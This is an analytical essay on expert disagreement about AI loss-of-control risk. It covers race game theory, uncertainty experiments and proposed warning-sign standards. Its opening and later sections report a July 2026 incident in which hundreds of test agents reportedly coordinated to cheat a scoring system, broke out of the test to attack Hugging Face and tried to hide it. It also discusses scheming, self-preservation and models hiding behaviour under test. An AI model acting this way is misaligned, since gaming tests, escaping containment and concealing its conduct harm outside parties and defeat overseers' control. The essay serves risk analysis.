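The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave researchers on both sides the same event to interpret. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know the attack was happening. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

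For worried researchers, the attack confirmed several predictions. The agents had pursued a goal in a way that nobody intended, cooperated without being told to, and done real damage outside a laboratory. Sceptics could point out that the agents were trying to raise a test score rather than gain power, that OpenAI had contained them badly, and that it regained control once it noticed. Tucker and colleagues blamed the company's poor oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued the year before that developers would deal with such failures as they arose. OpenAI's pause and new safeguards fit that expectation, although the safeguards came after the break-in.

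The clearest public shifts came from people who already took the danger seriously. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, now sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, so he mainly changed his view of how soon it could happen. Hinton's timescale also seems to have shortened. In December 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he has since told the BBC that a 10% chance, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable".

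*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several other estimates, which are hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if governments neither regulated AI nor coordinated a slowdown.

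The attack does not account for all of this. Many of these statements followed the resignation in early September of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how his warning drew in colleagues such as Hubinger. Irving and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the risk at 10% or more, spoke in a series of interviews by the campaign group Palisade Research. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they don't represent the field. Publicity may have led people to state views they had held for years.

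A poll taken after the attack suggests that opinion remained mixed. The news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% thought it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% preferred slower progress and the same share preferred faster. The two surveys' questions and samples differ too much to show whether opinion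 changed.

Even when both camps learn from the same event, they may not end up closer together. Suppose a worried researcher puts the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Both decide that an attack like the one in July was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By the rules of probability, the first should move to about 33% and the second to about 2%. The gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 31, even though they treated the evidence identically. The sceptic would reach 20% only if the attack were about 25 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one.

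The attack showed that AI agents can escape a test and attack an outsider against their developer's wishes. Experts still disagree about how bad loss of control could get, a split that Bengio and colleagues had already described in February. Whether it can happen at all in their strict sense also remains open, since it still hasn't happened. The two sides now disagree most sharply about recovery, specifically whether people could stop a much more capable group of agents as they stopped this one.

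### Observations that would change minds

Some researchers have said what evidence they would need to see. LeCun wrote in May 2024 that someone should have at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before we urgently work out how to control AI much smarter than people. He meant a cat's grasp of the physical world and ability to plan, so a model that wins mathematics prizes wouldn't meet his test. A robot that could learn to cope with an unfamiliar house as quickly as a cat does would come much closer.

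Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider if AI clearly beat trained people at persuasion or forecasting, or if it acquired power that nobody had meant to give it. The July attack was a small example of the latter, since the agents gained access to another company's computers. But they lost that access, and a sceptic could reasonably wait to see whether an AI system can keep such power once people try to take it back.

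Worried researchers have been most specific about the safety evidence they want. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Bengio, Russell and their co-authors proposed that developers of powerful systems should produce a mathematical proof of safety, or at least a calculated upper limit on the risk, based on an explicit model of how the system affects the world. A convincing guarantee for a highly capable agent would remove much of their reason for worry. Many engineers doubt that anyone could model the world well enough to provide one, so even a safe AI may be unable to meet this standard.

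It helps that the question Rosenberg's participants chose has a deadline. If evaluators find before 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the sceptics will have one less reason to be calm. If AI keeps improving and evaluators still find no such ability, the concerned group will have a reason to lower its estimates. The participants estimated that most of the gap between the two groups would remain in either case.

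How governments respond to smaller accidents could be another test. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models began two days after the survey closed, but they didn't count towards that forecast because the company had already released both models.

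## How much agreement restraint would need

A leader who took a risk estimate from one of these surveys would still have to decide how large a risk justifies holding back. That depends on what the state could win, what it could lose and what it expects its rival to do. A small model with two states shows how these three factors combine. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

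### A model with two states

Each state either holds back from building a powerful AI system or presses on. If only one presses on and nothing goes wrong, it gains *G* and its rival loses *D*. But if either presses on, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs each of them *L*. If both press on, the probability is *p′*, which is higher because each cuts corners to get ahead. Neither then expects a net gain from the race itself, because each is as likely to lose it as to win. One state's expected payoffs are:

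| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*D* − *pL* |
| Press on | (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* | −*p′L* |

If the state is sure that its rival will hold back, holding back is at least as good as pressing on when *p* is at least *G* / (*G* + *L*). With *G* and *D* at 10 and *L* at 100, this threshold is 10/110, or about 9%.

A leader who set *p* at 5%, the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, would press on, because she would expect to gain 9.5 and lose 5. A leader who used the mean answer, 16.2%, would hold back, because she would expect to gain 8.4 and lose 16.2. Two leaders could therefore make opposite decisions based on the same survey, even if they agreed about everything else.

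Neither figure answers this question. The survey covered all future AI advances, so it can't show how much one state's decision to build one system would add to the risk. Respondents could also assume that governments would step in. When Kestin and Soares adapted the survey question for their Harvard audience, they asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A researcher who answered 5% because she expected governments to act in time might give a much higher figure for an all-out race.

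*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same kind of threshold and uses it to argue that a race is avoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but the post argues that this is true of an AI race only while the risk of catastrophe is below the threshold. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make mutual restraint stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post responds to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who wrote that the logic of deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%". The threshold is that high only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

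Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also quotes, raised an objection that is harder to answer. He argued in 2024 that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also realise that economic and military dominance was at stake. In the model, their belief would then raise *G* as well as *L*. If both became ten times as large, the threshold would still be 9%. A leader's private interests could push it higher. As one reader of the post points out, superintelligence might let people live almost forever instead of dying of old age, so winning could be worth more to a leader personally than to the country.

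### What each state expects of the other

Suppose the leader who puts *p* at 16.2% isn't sure what her rival will do, and thinks that *p′* is 20%. If the rival holds back, she expects to lose 7.8 by pressing on and nothing by holding back. If the rival presses on, she expects to lose 20 by pressing on too and 24.6 by holding back. Holding back therefore leaves her 7.8 better off in the first case and 4.6 worse off in the second, so it is the better choice only if she thinks there is at least a 37% chance that the rival will hold back too.

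A rival who took *p* from the median would press on whatever the other state did. If *p* is 5% and *p′* is higher in the same proportion, at 6.2%, that rival expects to gain 4.5 by pressing on alone. If the other state also presses on, the rival expects to lose 6.2 by pressing on and 14.5 by holding back. So if the worried leader thinks there is less than a 37% chance that her rival took *p* from the mean, she presses on, even though she thinks the danger is great enough to justify restraint.

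Even a rival who shares her estimate may race, because that rival has the same doubts about her. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival shares her estimate and, if so, a 60% chance that the rival will trust her enough to hold back. She then sees only a 36% chance that the rival will hold back, so she races. Two leaders who had both read the mean could reason this way about each other and end up in a race neither wanted.

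A larger *L* changes this considerably. The table shows how likely a state must think its rival is to hold back before it will do the same.

| Cost of catastrophe (*L*) | Threshold if the rival is sure to hold back | Trust needed by a leader who read the mean | Trust needed by a leader who read the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 37% | Presses on regardless |
| 200 | 4.8% | 3% | 93% |
| 500 | 2.0% | None | 18% |
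| 1,000 | 1.0% | None | None |

If *L* is 500, the more worried leader holds back even when she is certain that her rival will race, because joining in would add too much to the danger. The less worried leader needs only modest trust in the rival to hold back. Two governments that agreed the catastrophe would be terrible could therefore disagree quite widely about its probability and still both hold back. But experts dispute the severity too. The result also holds only if a second racer makes catastrophe more likely. If *p′* were no higher than *p*, a state certain that its rival would race would always do better by racing too, as in Tan's "suicide region".

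According to the LessWrong post, how much a state loses by coming second (*D*) doesn't affect the threshold. This is correct, since *D* doesn't appear in it, but a larger *D* means each state needs more trust in its rival. If *L* is 100 and *D* is 50 instead of 10, the leader who read the mean has to believe there is an 83% chance that her rival will hold back.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how a state might earn such trust. It covers a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, rather than a decision not to build it, but the difficulty is similar. A promise is convincing only if a state with bad intentions would lose too much by making or breaking it. A visible pause meets this condition in the model. If the rival is holding back, a leader who read the median gives up an expected gain of 4.5 by pausing, while one who read the mean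 gives up nothing. Patell and Guest warn that intentions can change along with the people in office, so a pause by one president is weak evidence about the next. But they also point out that a state may not have to reassure its rival completely. In the model, raising the rival's confidence from 30% to 40% would be enough.

### How published race models treat belief

The best-known early model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the more the winner gave up, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The danger rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, partly because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to catch up. This is a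 reason not to share information about who is ahead, but it doesn't show that sharing information about the risk is harmful, because all the teams in the model already agree on how dangerous carelessness is.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, states can choose not to race at all. In its example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. (Read in the usual order, the paper's payoff table gives the 2 to the lone cooperator, which wouldn't produce a trust dilemma.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman note that the necessary confidence falls as the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual racing widens, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. They assume that both governments are well informed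 and that a race is extremely dangerous for both, but experts disagree about that danger.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Cooperation is more stable when the perceived risk exceeds the advantage of being first, but both countries may still speed up. Abraham and colleagues conclude that states will have reasons to accelerate until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. But they assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the risks alike, so their model can't show what happens when one government is much more worried than the other.

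Roussel and colleagues add uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. At the lower of two uncertainty levels they illustrate, their formulas imply that if losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, a state prefers to pause if its rival does too. Above about 8.9 times, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

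Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence could therefore make restraint easier, although sceptics usually raise it as a reason not to worry. Roussel and colleagues leave for future work the case in which two states have different beliefs about the cost. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Root finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

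### Not knowing where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested in the laboratory how people cooperate to avoid a shared catastrophe when they are uncertain about it. They put players in groups of ten and gave each player ten chips worth €0.10 and ten worth €1, which the player could keep or give to the group. Every chip given paid each member €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Players could first propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

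Some groups knew all these figures. Others faced impact uncertainty, knowing only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Most groups of both kinds gave enough to avoid the catastrophe. But when players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

Uncertainty about the threshold changes how much a single chip is worth. If a group is about to give exactly 150 chips and needs all of them, a player who withholds a €1 chip loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. Even with the €0.05 return, that is far less than the €1 the chip costs.

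In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups facing a wide range almost always failed, while groups facing a narrow one often succeeded, with a dividing line between the two rather than steady improvement. With the payoffs from 2012, the line should fall where the range is about 16 chips wide, since a €1 chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than that. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would make almost no difference to what players should do.

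The AI dispute involves both kinds of uncertainty. Experts disagree about how bad losing control would be, but that kind of uncertainty alone didn't stop the groups from cooperating. Like the groups that failed, the two states also don't know where the danger begins, because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. Either government can therefore always believe that one more step is probably safe.

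Suppose a leader knows that control will fail at one of the next 20 steps in capability, with each equally likely. Every step offers the same gain, and she accepts any risk below the 9% threshold. The first step carries a 5% risk, so she takes it. If control holds, the risk at the second step is about 5.3%, and she takes that one too. She stops before the tenth step, where the risk reaches about 9.1%. Each of the nine steps she took had a risk below the threshold, but together they carried a 45% chance of catastrophe.

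The experiments differ from an AI race in ways that mostly suggest restraint would be harder with AI. All the players knew that a threshold existed and had the same information about it, while some AI experts doubt that people will ever reach one. The loss was always at least €10, so no player had reason to think there might be none. Generous players could also make up for a selfish one, whereas a single state that presses on could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

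Rendall and colleagues warn that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one determines the outcome. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead.

Governments could replace the unknown threshold with an agreed one, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Each side would then know what counted as breaking the agreement. But groups in the laboratory cooperated because crossing the known threshold caused the catastrophe. A state that crossed an arbitrary limit might suffer nothing unless its rival noticed and responded.

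### When uncertainty helps

The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1989 that uncertainty can make international agreements easier to reach. Governments that don't know whether a set of rules will help or hurt them have reason to choose rules that would be fair in either case. Scholars call this the veil of uncertainty.

In the two-state model, not knowing who is ahead helps restraint most when the shared danger is moderate. With *L* at 30 and *p′* still at 20%, if neither state knows who would win a race, each expects to lose 6 from it, so both prefer a pact to hold back. If they learn that one of them is sure to win, that state expects to gain 8 and lose 6, so it refuses the pact. But if *L* is 100, even the sure winner expects to lose 12 overall and would still accept.

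Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding about capabilities supports Young, and Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be stable in more cases when rivals are uncertain who is ahead. For AI, some of that uncertainty has gone. Chris McGuire thinks the United States leads, with China close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, each government still has some doubt about who would win, but the Americans have less reason to accept equal limits.

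The economist Charles Kolstad's *Systematic uncertainty in self-enforcing international environmental agreements* (2007) models treaties between countries that are unsure about costs and benefits that affect all of them alike. This uncertainty reduced the number of countries that would join a stable agreement. Learning the true costs and benefits could raise or lower that number, depending on the circumstances. Young was writing about countries that don't know which of them will lose. Expert disagreement about loss of control is mostly about how much all countries would lose, as in Kolstad's models, so the veil of uncertainty gives little reason to welcome it.

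### Four standards of agreement

Governments could demand near-unanimity among experts that loss of control is likely before they hold back. Such agreement would make restraint much easier, because each leader could assume that her rival had heard the same warning from almost every adviser. But experts are far from agreeing: in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, only 26% of those who answered gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of 25% or more. The standard is also stricter than the model requires. A leader who holds back at a 9% risk of catastrophe doesn't need experts to think that catastrophe is likely. If she waited until they did, she would keep racing at risks she considers unacceptable.

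A majority of researchers who put the risk at or above a set probability is closer to what such a leader needs. Researchers just meet this standard at 10%, since 51% of those who answered in 2024 gave at least that figure. But the next survey could reverse such a narrow result, and the question covered more than loss of control. Researchers clearly don't meet the standard at 25%. The two governments might also choose different probabilities, since each has its own view of what winning is worth. Even at 10%, a rival who preferred to press on could still side with the other 49%.

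Rendall and colleagues ask for much less. They argue that the possible harm is so great that even someone who thinks the danger probably isn't real would be foolish to ignore it. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that people found viruses hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

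Experts largely agree that nobody can rule the danger out, which meets this standard. The UN panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who call catastrophic misalignment speculative, say only that the true risk might be zero. A few researchers would still object, such as the 8% in the Cybernews poll who said a major risk from self-improving AI within five years was not at all plausible.

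The weakness of this standard is that it covers both a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-two risk. In the model, the smaller risk justifies restraint only if *L* is about 10,000, or a thousand times the value of winning. Nobody can rule out disaster from restraint either, for example if it lets a less careful state build the system first.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) write in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make decision-makers treat loss of control as a security priority. A government could do that by paying for research and emergency planning while continuing to build AI. With *L* at 100, the leader who puts the risk at 5% would take this course.

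Their main proposal suggests a fourth standard, agreement on warning signs that would trigger restraint. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate threats. They list seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
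- pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

Six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5, measure how far the problem has spread. At Level 1, people have seen signs of it only in research or controlled tests. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across several deployments, and at Level 5 the means of control no longer work.

Two governments could commit to stopping at an agreed sign without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a sceptical government thinks there is a 2% chance that the sign will appear. If stopping would mean losing a gain of 10 units, its expected loss from promising to stop is only 0.2 units. A worried government that expects the sign to appear values the same promise highly. Their disagreement makes the bargain easier, because each expects to do well out of it.

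Governments have not agreed on any such sign. When the United States and China announced their incident channel in September 2026, they had not settled which incidents would justify using it, let alone which would stop a training run. The July attack on Hugging Face shows how hard agreement could be. One official could place it at Level 4 because the agents tried to hide their conduct and did measurable harm, while another could place it much lower because it arose from a controlled test.

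A warning sign also has to arrive in time, and models that recognise tests might hide it. Barrett and Dannenberg's second experiment suggests that even early warnings would change how states behaved only if they greatly narrowed the uncertainty.

### Who has to prove the case

Under all four standards, states may build until experts agree on something that counts against building. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, reversed this in its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. Bengio and Hinton signed it. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom have posts at the institute, cite the institute's finding that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until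 developers can show that it is safe and controllable.

Under this rule, disagreement among experts becomes a reason for restraint, because Bengio and Yudkowsky could prevent a consensus on safety as easily as LeCun and Mitchell can prevent one on danger. If both governments adopted the rule, they would also not need to guess which survey figure the other had read. Washington can't easily tell how much Beijing fears losing control, but both can see that scientists have reached no consensus that superintelligence would be safe, and that fact is already close to common knowledge. The two governments would still need to trust each other to keep to the rule, and a government would be unlikely to adopt it unless it already took the danger seriously.

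The objection to shifting the burden of proof is that developers may be unable to meet it. Nobody can observe how a superintelligence behaves before someone builds one, and a safe system might be impossible to prove safe. A rule that sounds like a delay could then become a permanent ban, which a determined minority of experts could keep in place. Aircraft makers also have to show that a new plane is safe before it carries passengers, but they do this by passing a regulator's published tests, not by getting nearly all engineers to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about liberty also applies, because the rule would restrict people over a danger that reasonable people dispute.

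Supporters can answer that a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken launch. This is a good answer if the catastrophe is extinction and the delay applies to everyone. It is weaker if a rival uses the delay to gain a lasting advantage, or if the technology would have saved many lives in the meantime. The rule could also forbid risks that a leader would accept. At a 2% risk, the leader in the model expects to gain 9.8 and lose 2 by pressing on alone, but few scientists would call a 2% chance of catastrophe safe.

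The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", Roussel and colleagues report. It pointed out that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Wu announced the plan in September 2025, the month before the statement appeared. The objection is strongest against an American moratorium that China doesn't join. To object to a ban covering both countries on these grounds, critics would have to show that China would refuse it or cheat, and an investment plan announced while no ban existed is weak evidence of either.
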